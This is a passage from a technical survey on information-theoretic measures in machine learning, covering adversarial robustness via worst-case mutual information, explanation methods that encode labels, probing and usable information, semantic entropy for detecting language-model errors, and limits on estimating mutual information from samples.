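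Other researchers penalise that amplification directly. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) describes a version with an extra penalty on Fisher information:

$$\Phi(T|X) = \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\log p(T|x)\right|^2$$

This measures how strongly the distribution of $T$ responds to a very small change in the input. When $T$ is a single number with Gaussian noise of fixed standard deviation $\sigma$, it is the average squared slope of the mean, divided by $\sigma^2$, so a network that amplifies small differences gets a larger penalty. *Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness* replaces mutual information with HSIC, which can account for distances between inputs, and proves that penalizing HSIC reduces a classifier's sensitivity to adversarial examples. BiDO's results under AutoAttack suggest that a less sensitive classifier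 can still be vulnerable to them.

Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, object that Fisher information captures only average sensitivity near ordinary data. They let an attacker move every input by up to a distance $\epsilon$, and define the vulnerability of a representation $g$ as the most information it can lose:

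$$\text{RV}_\epsilon(g) = \sup_{X'}\big[I(X;g(X)) - I(X';g(X'))\big]$$

Here $X'$ is any distribution of inputs the attacker can produce. This definition includes both the worst case and distance, and it reverses the bottleneck's advice. For $k$ equally common classes, Zhu, Zhang and Evans prove that no classifier using the representation can have an accuracy under attack above

$$\frac{\min_{X'} I(X';g(X')) + \ln 2}{\ln k}$$

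with the information in nats. A robust representation must therefore keep a lot of information about the input even under the worst attack. With ten classes, a worst-case value of 1.08 nats limits accuracy to 77%. A high value doesn't guarantee robustness, because the information may be about something other than the label.

They used this quantity to train a representation on CIFAR-10 without labels, then trained a small classifier on top of it. The table gives accuracy on ordinary images and on images altered by projected gradient descent, with changes of up to 8/255.

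| Representation | Classifier on top | Ordinary images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mutual information | Ordinary training | 58.8% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary mutual information | Adversarial training | 29.8% | 15.1% |
| Worst-case mutual information | Ordinary training | 62.5% | 14.1% |
| Worst-case mutual information | Adversarial training | 52.3% | 31.5% |
| Whole network trained adversarially with labels | – | 70.7% | 40.5% |

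The worst-case representation is clearly more robust than the ordinary one, although the evaluation didn't include AutoAttack. Training it involves attacking the inputs at every stage, which makes the method a form of adversarial training without labels.

The networks in these experiments are deterministic, so the problem of infinite information also applies to them. Zhu, Zhang and Evans estimated that the outputs of standard CIFAR-10 classifiers carry at most 1.25 nats about ordinary images, and those of robust classifiers up to 1.75. But the outputs of a classifier that is right 86% of the time on ten equally common classes must carry at least about 1.6 nats, and their simplest standard network was that accurate. The estimates for standard networks are therefore too low, and an accuracy limit calculated from them could be too low.

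## Transparency as the information an explanation carries

Developers usually try to lower mutual information to improve privacy, fairness or robustness. For transparency they want to raise it, because people should learn something from an explanation about how the model reached its answer. Kumar and colleagues scored interpretability by how much the data revealed about class labels, which does little to explain a decision. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) had already used mutual information more directly, to choose which parts of an input to show a user.

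### Picking the most informative features

Their method, L2X, highlights a few features of each input, such as ten words of a film review that a classifier has labelled positive. An explainer $\mathcal{E}$ looks at the input $X$ and picks a set $S$ of $k$ features. Training searches for the explainer that achieves

$$\max_{\mathcal{E}}\ I(X_S;Y) \quad\text{with } S=\mathcal{E}(X)$$

Here $X_S$ denotes the selected features and $Y$ denotes the classifier's output, not the true label. Chen and colleagues prove that the best explainer picks, for each input, the features that give the classifier's output the shortest expected code. The proof assumes that the choice of features reveals nothing by itself, an assumption that later turned out to be the method's weak point.

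Nobody can compute $I(X_S;Y)$ directly for text or images, so L2X uses the same lower bound as FR-Train's discriminators. A second network, the predictor, receives only the selected features and assigns a probability to each possible output. The explainer and the predictor train together to raise the bound. Gradient-based training can't differentiate through the discrete choice of features, so during training L2X multiplies the features by random weights that mostly lie close to 0 or 1. Once trained, the explainer selects features for each new input in a single pass. LIME and SHAP, two popular methods, run the classifier on thousands of altered copies of the input for every explanation.

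Chen and colleagues tested L2X on film reviews averaging 231 words. When they hid everything except the ten words L2X selected, the classifier gave the same answer for more than 90% of reviews. Crowdworkers who saw only those words agreed with the classifier 84.4% of the time. On images of the digits 3 and 8, four of 49 patches were enough to reproduce the classifier's answer in 95.8% of cases.

They also built artificial data in which one feature acts as a switch that determines whether features 2 to 5 or features 6 to 9 affect the label, so five of the ten features matter for any given input. L2X did better than the competing methods on this data. But the score was the median rank of the five relevant features, and a method that ranks the switch last and the other four first still gets a perfect median of 3. The test therefore couldn't show whether L2X had found the switch.

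### Explanations that encode the answer

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained L2X on all ten MNIST digits and let it select a single pixel. Its predictor identified the digit from that pixel 96.0% of the time, nearly as often as a network given the whole image (97.8%).

An explanation that shows only one pixel of a handwritten digit can reveal the digit through the pixel's position, even though the pixel itself contains little information. An explainer network that recognises the digit might select one particular pixel for every 0, another for every 1, and so on. The predictor network learns this code because the two train together. There are 784 possible positions, so the selection can carry up to 9.6 bits, and identifying the digit takes only 3.3. The mutual information between explanation and output is then high, but the pixel doesn't help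 a person understand why the image looks like a 7.

Limiting the number of features doesn't prevent this. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, a method that trains both networks together and penalises each selected feature does best by selecting at most one.

Jethani and colleagues test for encoding with EVAL-X, a separate predictor. During its training, a coin toss decides whether each pixel is visible, so the pattern of visible pixels carries no information about the digit and the predictor can't learn a code. Their repaired method, REAL-X, trains its own predictor in the same way, then trains the explainer to select features that help that predictor. The table compares REAL-X with L2X and two other methods that train the explainer and predictor together. BASE-X is a version of REAL-X with joint training,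 built as a control.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Always answering "1", the most common digit in the test images, would also give an accuracy of 11.4%. EVAL-X's estimate is an extrapolation, because it trained on images with about half of their pixels visible and almost never saw one with only one visible. But no plausible correction would bring the estimate close to 96%.

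In detecting an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, L2X scored 75.0% with its own predictor but 54.0% under EVAL-X, which is close to chance. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the others ranged from 2.29 to 3.57.

Jethani and colleagues also measured how often explainers select a switch like the one in the artificial data. On three similar datasets, L2X selected the switch for 24% to 62% of inputs, and REAL-X selected it for every input. In medicine, troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, can act as a switch. If it is abnormal, a heart scan may be the best guide to whether a patient with chest pain will survive, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. An explainer that shows only the relevant scan omits the troponin result that made it relevant.

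### Scoring the encoding itself

A method can also easily score well on EVAL-X without explaining anything. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, took a classifier's prediction for a film review and selected the ten words in the review most typical of that prediction in the training data. EVAL-X recovered the right label from these words 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the classifier itself. With 100 words, it did so 92.4% of the time. The procedure never examined how the classifier works, and would have selected the same words for any other classifier that made the same prediction. It scored well because words such as "captivating" do carry information about whether a review is positive.

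Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a precise definition. An explanation encodes if the fact that these features were the ones selected says something about the label beyond what their values say. They measure this with conditional mutual information. Let $E_v$ be 1 if the explainer selects the set $v$ and 0 otherwise, and let $a$ be the values of the features in $v$. The amount of encoding is the average, over the explanations that the method produces, of

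$$I(E_v;Y\,|\,X_v=a)$$

Their STRIPE-X score subtracts this amount, multiplied by a weight $\alpha$, from the EVAL-X score, which is the average log probability of the label given the selected values.

A toy example by Puli and colleagues fits the troponin case. Suppose troponin, the heart scan and the X-ray are each independently abnormal half the time, and the relevant scan predicts the outcome correctly in 90% of patients. The table gives the scores in bits with $\alpha=20$, the weight in their experiments. A score of −1 is no better than a coin toss.

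| What the explanation shows | EVAL-X | Encoding | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troponin and the relevant scan | −0.47 | 0 | −0.47 |
| Always the heart scan | −0.88 | 0 | −0.88 |
| Always troponin | −1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Only the relevant scan | −0.64 | 0.15 | −3.57 |

A heart scan by itself correctly predicts the outcome 70% of the time. If the explainer shows the scan only when troponin is abnormal, the scan's prediction is right 90% of the time, because the explainer's choice depends on the troponin result, which the explanation leaves out. EVAL-X gives its best score to the complete explanation in the first row. Among one-feature explanations, however, it scores the encoding explanation in the last row above both non-encoding ones, while STRIPE-X ranks it last.

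REAL-X also has this weakness. When Puli and colleagues limited it to one feature, it left out the switch for at least 80% of inputs in a simulation. In a test with images of cats and dogs, where a colour patch determined which of two animal pictures set the label, it left out the colour patch every time. Its perfect results in the earlier experiments depended on being able to select more features.

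Language models that explain their own answers can also encode. Puli and colleagues wrote reviews that used one adjective for the reviewer's day and another for the film, then ended with either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". They asked Meta's Llama 3 to judge the film and to select every word it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that applied to the film but left out the closing sentence, even though that sentence determined which adjective applied. A reader would wrongly conclude from the explanation that the closing sentence didn't matter.

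Methods that aren't trained to produce explanations can also encode. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) tested common techniques that score the importance of each feature, and found that on harder artificial datasets the pattern of hidden features consistently carried information. STRIPE-X can detect such cases, but only as well as its own models estimate the probabilities. Puli and colleagues prove that a large enough $\alpha$ ranks any non-encoding explanation above any encoding one, but the $\alpha$ required depends on the two explanations. A large $\alpha$ also magnifies estimation errors, which can give a non-encoding explanation a bad score. The definition of encoding doesn't yet cover free-text explanations, which can give away the answer through their wording.

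### What a model's internal representation contains

Some researchers highlight features of the input, while others examine what the model's internal representation of a sentence contains. To test for a property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, they train a second model, called a probe, to predict it from the representation. If the probe succeeds, they conclude that the representation contains the property. Many prefer simple probes, because a powerful one might learn the task by itself.

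In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) treat probing as estimating the mutual information between a property, such as a word's part of speech, and the model's representation of the word. A probe gives a lower bound on mutual information, as L2X's predictor does, so on this view researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex.

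The model computes its representation from the sentence, so by the data-processing inequality the representation can't contain more information about grammar than the sentence does. It almost certainly doesn't contain less, because two different sentences practically never produce exactly the same list of numbers, and, as with images, a network that gives every input a different representation loses no information. Such a network would score just as well with random weights, so a perfect probe would measure how much information sentences carry about grammar, regardless of what the model had learned.

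Real probes are imperfect and can miss information that a representation contains. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, with fastText, which represents a word by the same numbers in every sentence. In English, a word's part of speech has an entropy of 3.61 bits. The best probes left 0.23 bits of uncertainty with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. In six of the 11 languages they tested, BERT appeared to contain less information than fastText. It cannot actually contain less, because its representation also identifies the word, but the information was harder for the probes to extract. For a word's grammatical role, which depends more on context, BERT's advantage was at most 12% of the entropy.

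These differences concern how easily a probe can extract the information, which mutual information doesn't measure. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should measure ease of extraction instead, but didn't propose how.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues had proposed one a few months earlier in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). Mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, so an encrypted message scores as high as its plain text. Xu and colleagues replace this observer with a chosen set of models $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear classifiers or all neural networks of a certain design.

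The uncertainty about $Y$ that remains for this set is the average surprise of its best member:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big]$$

Without any input, the best member can only make the same prediction every time, and its average surprise is $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$. Usable information is the improvement that the input makes possible:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|X)$$

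Every model in the set must be able to ignore its input, so that usable information is never negative. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains all possible models, usable information equals mutual information.

Suppose a one-bit message means "attack" or "wait" with equal probability, and the sender encrypts it by flipping the bit only if a secret key bit is 1. An observer who has both the encrypted bit and the key has 1 bit of information about the message. But if the observer can use only logistic regression, which gives each bit a weight and adds them up, the usable information is zero, because neither bit alone is informative about the message and the best weighted sum still gives "attack" and "wait" equal probability. If someone decrypts the message by checking whether the two bits differ, logistic regression can use the resulting bit, and the usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit.

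Processing can therefore create usable information, although by the data-processing inequality it cannot increase mutual information. This matches what people expect of a neural network, whose layers turn pixels into features that a simple classifier can use to recognise a cat. Usable information can also differ by direction. With a suitable cipher and a known public key, anybody can compute the encrypted text from the message but not the reverse, so the message holds more usable information about the encrypted text than the encrypted text does about the message.

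One objection is that the result depends on $\mathcal{V}$. In the example, replacing logistic regression with a small neural network raises the usable information from 0 to 1 bit, although the data are the same. Two researchers who probe the same representation with different sets of models can therefore report different amounts and both be right. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) acknowledges that the amount depends on the biases and expressiveness of the model that reads the representation. Xu and colleagues consider it an advantage that the assumption is explicit, and they prove that a large enough sample gives a reliable estimate when $\mathcal{V}$ has limited complexity.

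Whether the dependence on $\mathcal{V}$ matters varies with the purpose. Someone who plans to train a linear classifier on a representation can choose $\mathcal{V}$ to be the linear classifiers and get a useful answer. In privacy, the dependence removes the main attraction of mutual information, because a release with no usable information for linear models may reveal everything to an attacker with a neural network. For explanations, the relevant observer is a person, who can't use L2X's single pixel without learning the code that the predictor has learned. Usable information describes this failure well, but nobody knows how to write down the set of predictions that a loan officer or a patient could make.

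The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) describes a proposal that accounts for the user differently. It scores an explanation by its conditional mutual information with the prediction, given the user's background. Someone who knows linear algebra would therefore receive a different explanation from someone who doesn't. The score still assumes that users extract all the information the explanation contains.

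### Whether people understand more

The human tests of L2X and REAL-X don't show whether a high score means better understanding of the model. In the L2X test, Chen and colleagues' crowdworkers judged whether a review was positive, which they could do from the selected words without knowing how the classifier worked. In the REAL-X test, radiologists judged whether they could make a diagnosis from the selected regions.

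Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, compared human and automatic evaluations of three explanation methods. They used each method to rank the pixels in photographs of happy and angry faces, then revealed between 5% and 60% of each photograph, starting with the highest-ranked pixels. The 62 participants were consistently most accurate with a method called guided backpropagation and least accurate with plain gradients. The automatic score, which measured how well the classifier itself recognised the same partial images, produced no stable ranking, and in some cases plain gradients came first. Scores that use a model in place of a human reader, including those based on mutual information, may therefore not reflect how useful an explanation is to people. However, the participants saw only ten faces, and they were asked to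 recognise emotions rather than predict the classifier's output.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested prediction by showing 200 people graphs of artificial data with a highlighted region and asking which of two classes a simulated AI would choose. Because they had designed the AI, they knew which region it used and could make the highlighting overlap with that region by exactly 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Each participant saw the same level of overlap throughout 20 practice rounds and 20 test rounds.

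People predicted the AI less accurately when its highlighting was 70% or 55% correct than when it was fully correct. Accuracy did not differ between 70% and 55%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. A developer who raises the correctness of an explanation from 85% to 95% may therefore not help users. Even with fully correct highlighting, only some participants did much better than chance, and some of those who predicted well described the wrong pattern when Baer and colleagues asked what the AI had used. Participants' ratings were related to their accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct, so asking users whether they understand is a poor substitute for testing them.

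The experiment doesn't directly test mutual information or usable information, because overlap isn't measured in bits and highlighting that misses part of the region may still reveal the class. It does show that people can fail to use information they are shown, and any score computed without people won't capture that failure.

User studies are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use a model in place of the user. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains two models to predict a third, one with explanations and one without, and scores the explanations by the difference in accuracy. This score resembles usable information, with accuracy in place of log probability and the trained model in place of a person. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a language model tries to predict another model's answers. Rewriting the most important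 evidence as fluent prose improved its predictions very little, so content seems to matter more than style, at least when the predictor is a language model. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models in this role can bypass the explanation. When that happens, a correct prediction doesn't show whether the explanation would help a person.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, measure the value of an explanation by how much it improves a specific decision. They distinguish the most that any decision-maker could gain from the explanation, the part of that gain that people don't already achieve unaided, and what people actually gain when they receive it. Mutual information and usable information can at best help estimate the first two, while measuring the third requires an experiment with people.

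Some evidence links the second amount to benefits. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) found that people improved more with help from an AI model when its predictions contained more information they weren't already using. The paper measured information by its value for a decision rather than in bits, and measured benefit by how well people and the model performed together. That performance can improve without people understanding the model, since they can follow good advice from it.

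## Entropy as a warning that a language model may be wrong

An explanation is of little use if the answer is wrong. Under the Expert Group's guidelines, systems should be accurate and reliable and have a fallback plan. No language model is always right, and a fallback plan needs a trigger. If a system flags doubtful answers, people can check those and rely on the rest. Without that signal, true and false answers may sound equally confident, so people must check everything or risk relying on a false answer. Kumar and colleagues built error estimates into their models for a similar reason.

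One possible signal is how much a model's answers vary when somebody asks the same question repeatedly.

### Counting meanings, not wordings

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues try to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which they call confabulations. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D, even though only the random seed had changed.

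The ordinary entropy of a model's output is a poor guide to such errors, because it treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different outcomes. Semantic entropy ignores differences in wording. Farquhar and colleagues compute it in three steps:

1. They sample ten answers to the same question.
2. They put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. Another language model makes this judgement.
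3. They add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

For a question $x$ and groups of answers $c$, the result is

$$SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c|x)\log_2 P(c|x)$$

If a developer doesn't reveal the model's probabilities, $P(c|x)$ can be the share of the ten answers in each group. This discrete version performed about as well.

Suppose a model answers the question "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times, with a different wording each time. Six answers mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The discrete semantic entropy is

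$$-0.6\log_2 0.6 - 0.3\log_2 0.3 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 1.30 \text{ bits}$$

The table compares this with other possible sets of ten answers.

| Ten answers, all worded differently | Entropy over wordings (bits) | Semantic entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| All mean Canberra | 3.32 | 0 |
| Six Canberra, three Sydney, one Melbourne | 3.32 | 1.30 |
| Ten different cities | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| All mean Sydney | 3.32 | 0 |

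When the score is above a chosen threshold, a system can decline to answer, warn the user or look the answer up. In the last row, the system would do none of these.

### The first results

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions: trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google searches and simple maths problems. They measured success with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

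Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy scored 0.790 and entropy over wordings scored 0.691. Showing the model its own sampled answers and asking it whether the main one was true scored 0.698. A classifier trained to predict from the model's internal representation of a question whether the model would answer correctly scored 0.687.

A long answer makes many claims, and a second version may simply make different ones, so Farquhar and colleagues tested each claim separately. They split 21 biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, they had a model write questions that the claim would answer, asked GPT-4 each question three more times, and averaged the semantic entropy over the questions. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

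### Newer models

Later tests have mostly produced lower scores. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports averages of 0.76 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.71 for Mistral 7B over three question sets. Semantic entropy was still the best of the six methods in the main comparison. Its scores changed relatively little when the researchers used a language model to judge correctness instead of a crude test based on shared words. But simple statistics about the length of the answers did about as well.

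*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang et al., 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets. The table gives AUROC for question answering. Perplexity measures how improbable the words of a single answer are under the model. SAPLMA is a classifier trained on the internal representations of answers labelled true or false.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
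| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| SAPLMA | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

On maths problems, semantic entropy scored between 0.51 and 0.62. Part of the gap from the original results may be because Li and colleagues sampled five answers instead of ten and included multiple-choice questions. The main results in both comparisons come from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the largest commercial systems.

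Semantic entropy may be more useful as one signal among several. In *BEACON* (2026), it scored 0.595 by itself, while the best run of a detector that combined it with 30 other features scored 0.825.

### The same mistake every time

Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't cover errors a model makes consistently, such as a misconception learned from its training data. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested detectors separately on self-consistent errors and on errors that varied. They sampled 15 answers to each question a model had got wrong, and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer. The table gives the range of AUROC over four models and two datasets.

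| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Classifier on the model's internal representation | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| The same, with a second model's representation added | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

Semantic entropy often did worse than guessing at detecting self-consistent errors. These errors have an entropy of about zero, while some correct answers vary a little, so the wrong answers look safer than the correct ones.

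Larger models don't solve the problem. Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, varying errors became much rarer as size increased, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. They therefore made up a growing share of all errors.

Rephrasing the question exposes some of these errors. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) varied the wording, instructions and sampling settings for questions that two models had answered incorrectly. Some variation produced the correct answer for 62% of the questions, but for 36% the models gave confident wrong answers every time. When one of the instructions invited the models to say "I don't know", this share fell to 4%. On average, seven uncertainty-based detectors missed half of these remaining errors. They gave their highest scores to answers that already expressed doubt, where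 a user least needs a warning. Kim and colleagues did not test semantic entropy, which can give such answers its lowest score. Ten replies of "I don't know" all mean the same, so their entropy is zero. In the biography test, Farquhar and colleagues therefore set the score to its maximum if more than half of the replies were refusals.

In long answers, one error can make the next harder to detect. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that semantic entropy was about 30% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run. There were almost four times as many of these later claims as first ones. A likely reason for the lower entropy is that the model writes later claims to fit what it has already written, which leaves less room for variation.

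*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* suggests semantic entropy as a safety gate in clinical workflows, but a gate that detects only disagreement between answers would miss a dosage error that the model always repeats. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) uses low semantic entropy to select a model's own answers as training data. An error that the model makes consistently would pass this filter, and training on it could entrench the mistake.

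### Noise and ignorance

A second model may not repeat the first one's mistake. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same errors consistently. A common way of splitting uncertainty takes account of such disagreement. Let $Y$ be the answer and let $\Theta$ stand for which of several plausible models is correct. Then

$$H(Y) = H(Y|\Theta) + I(Y;\Theta)$$

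The first term on the right is the average entropy of each model's own predictions. Researchers usually interpret it as noise in the data, or "aleatoric" uncertainty, which would remain even if they knew the correct model. The mutual information measures how much the models disagree. Researchers interpret it as ignorance, or "epistemic" uncertainty, which more data could reduce. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) calls this decomposition arguably the most common approach based on entropy.

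If one model always answers "Sydney" and another always answers "Canberra", each has an entropy of zero, but the mutual information between answer and model is one bit. If both models give each answer half the time, the mutual information is zero and the average entropy is one bit. Farquhar and colleagues sample from a single model, so strictly speaking they measure only its contribution to the average entropy, although they use this measurement to detect a lack of knowledge.

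Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the equation but argue that its terms don't measure noise and ignorance. Suppose a system has to predict "yes" or "no" but is unsure of the true probability of "yes". The table gives the three quantities, in bits, for different beliefs about that probability.

| Belief about the probability of "yes" | Total | "Noise" | "Ignorance" |
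|---|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| It is either 0 or 1, with equal chances | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second row is the standard way to represent knowing nothing, so ignorance should be highest there. But mutual information is highest in the third row, where the system has ruled out every value except two. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses, not ignorance. The total is the same in all three rows because it depends only on the average probability.

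A measure of ignorance should also stay the same when the range of plausible values shifts but keeps its width. But mutual information is higher for values from 0.45 to 0.85 than for values from 0.3 to 0.7. Wimmer and colleagues report 0.08 and 0.04 bits, though an exact calculation gives about 0.043 and 0.039, so the effect is small in this case.

They also object to adding the two terms. Before a system has seen any data, its ignorance and its total uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If both use the same scale, subtracting ignorance from total uncertainty leaves zero for noise, even if the outcome is as random as a coin toss.

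Their experiments with image classifiers showed similar problems. As the training data grew, the estimate of noise fell in three of four cases, although the images were just as noisy. The estimate had apparently included some of the classifier's ignorance. When they shrank handwritten digits to 3 by 3 pixels, an ensemble of ten networks became much less accurate, but its measured ignorance barely changed.

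Despite this criticism, disagreement between models can still be useful as a warning, because it would expose an error that only one of them makes. But low mutual information is poor evidence of knowledge, because models that learned the same misconception would also agree.

### The cost of asking again

*Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the computation such methods need grows roughly in proportion to the number of answers sampled. Sampling fewer answers reduces computation but misses more disagreement. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, ten samples all agree in about 35% of cases, and five samples in about 59%. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy, which needed 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance.

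Repeated sampling takes especially large amounts of computation for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before each answer. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three such models on 17 tasks. They measured the share of answers that match the most common one, which is closely related to semantic entropy, and combined it with the confidence, in percent, that the model reported in its answers. With two samples, the combination had an average AUROC of 0.84 in maths, 0.80 in other technical subjects and 0.75 in the humanities. Either signal alone scored lower in all three areas, even with eight samples. A developer with a limited budget would therefore do better to add the model's reported confidence than to pay for six more answers.

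### Deciding whether two answers agree

Semantic entropy also depends on the tool that groups the answers. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model sometimes said that a television service had launched on 1 October 1998 and sometimes said only that it had launched in 1998. The tool put these answers in separate groups because the year doesn't imply the day. If ten answers split evenly between the two groups, the semantic entropy is one bit, even though none of the answers contradict each other.

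For single sentences, Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to group the answers, because its judgements agreed well with people's. For the biographies, they used a smaller model and a looser rule: two answers match if one implies the other and neither contradicts the other. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) converts each answer into a list of numbers and groups answers whose similarity exceeds 0.75. This cut-off could easily group "KRAS G12C" with "KRAS G12D", since they differ by one letter. Because the grouping methods differ, two studies can report different "semantic entropy" scores for the same answers.

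### Reading the internal representation

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) reduces the computation needed by training a probe to predict from a model's internal representation whether semantic entropy would be high. Once trained, the probe needs only one answer, without repeated sampling or grouping, and can even make its prediction before the model starts to answer. It detected errors better than probes trained directly on correct and incorrect answers when the tasks were unfamiliar, but worse when they were familiar.

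In Li and colleagues' question-answering tests, the probe scored between 0.65 and 0.81 and beat semantic entropy on three of the four models. Semantic entropy computed from five samples is noisy, and training the probe on many questions may average out some of that noise. But a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would also miss every self-consistent error.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, question many of the high scores reported for detectors that read a model's internal representations. In four of the six datasets they examined, the prompt contained the correct answer. On one of these, a simple comparison of texts scored 0.98 without using the model. On HaluBench, where models answer freely, two probes trained on labelled errors scored about 0.91, while semantic entropy probes and other methods without such labels were close to chance. On RAGTruth, which tests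 whether answers are faithful to supplied documents, all 22 detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

Theory also gives a reason to expect labelled errors to help. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that reliable detection is possible if the detector learns from labelled incorrect statements as well as correct ones. With only correct examples, the task is equivalent to identifying a language from sample sentences, which is known to be very hard. But somebody has to supply the labels, and the labels may not cover the topics users ask about. Tan and colleagues' classifier scored between 0.75 and 0.86 on self-consistent errors when it was trained and tested on the same dataset, but between 0.69 and 0.79 when it was trained on one dataset and tested on the other.

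## Whether the quantities can be estimated from data

Nobody knows the true distribution of loan applicants, photographs or a language model's answers, so all of these measures must be estimated from finite samples. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers per question, and Xu used batches of training records. Estimates from small samples can be badly wrong, and some estimation methods tend to make a system look safer or fairer than it is.

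### A limit on what a sample can certify

Suppose an auditor wants to certify that two variables share at least a certain amount of information, without assuming anything about their distribution. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that the certified amount can grow only with the logarithm of the sample size. If a method gives a valid lower bound with 99% probability for every possible distribution, then its result on $N$ samples (at least 50) will almost always be at most

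$$2\ln N + 5 \text{ nats}$$

With a million samples, an auditor can certify at most about 33 nats. A related theorem covers the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ when the auditor knows $P$ exactly but has only samples from $Q$. The limit for $N$ samples is $\ln N$, or about 14 nats for a million.

The proof for the divergence replaces $Q$ with a mixture that draws from $P$ with probability $1/N$ and from $Q$ otherwise. The mixture gives every outcome at least $1/N$ of its probability under $P$, so the divergence from $P$ to the mixture is at most $\ln N$. But at least a quarter of the time, $N$ draws from the mixture all come from $Q$, so they can't be distinguished from a sample of $Q$ itself. An auditor who certified a divergence above $\ln N$ after seeing such draws would be wrong too often when the mixture was the true distribution.

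For mutual information, the argument resembles the birthday problem. Suppose each record determines a code, so that the mutual information between the two equals the code's entropy. If there are 50 million equally common codes, the entropy is 17.7 nats, and 1,000 records all have different codes 99% of the time. If there are a trillion trillion equally common codes, the entropy is 55 nats, and the 1,000 records almost certainly all have different codes too. The auditor can't tell the two cases apart, and so can't certify more than about 18 nats from 1,000 records.

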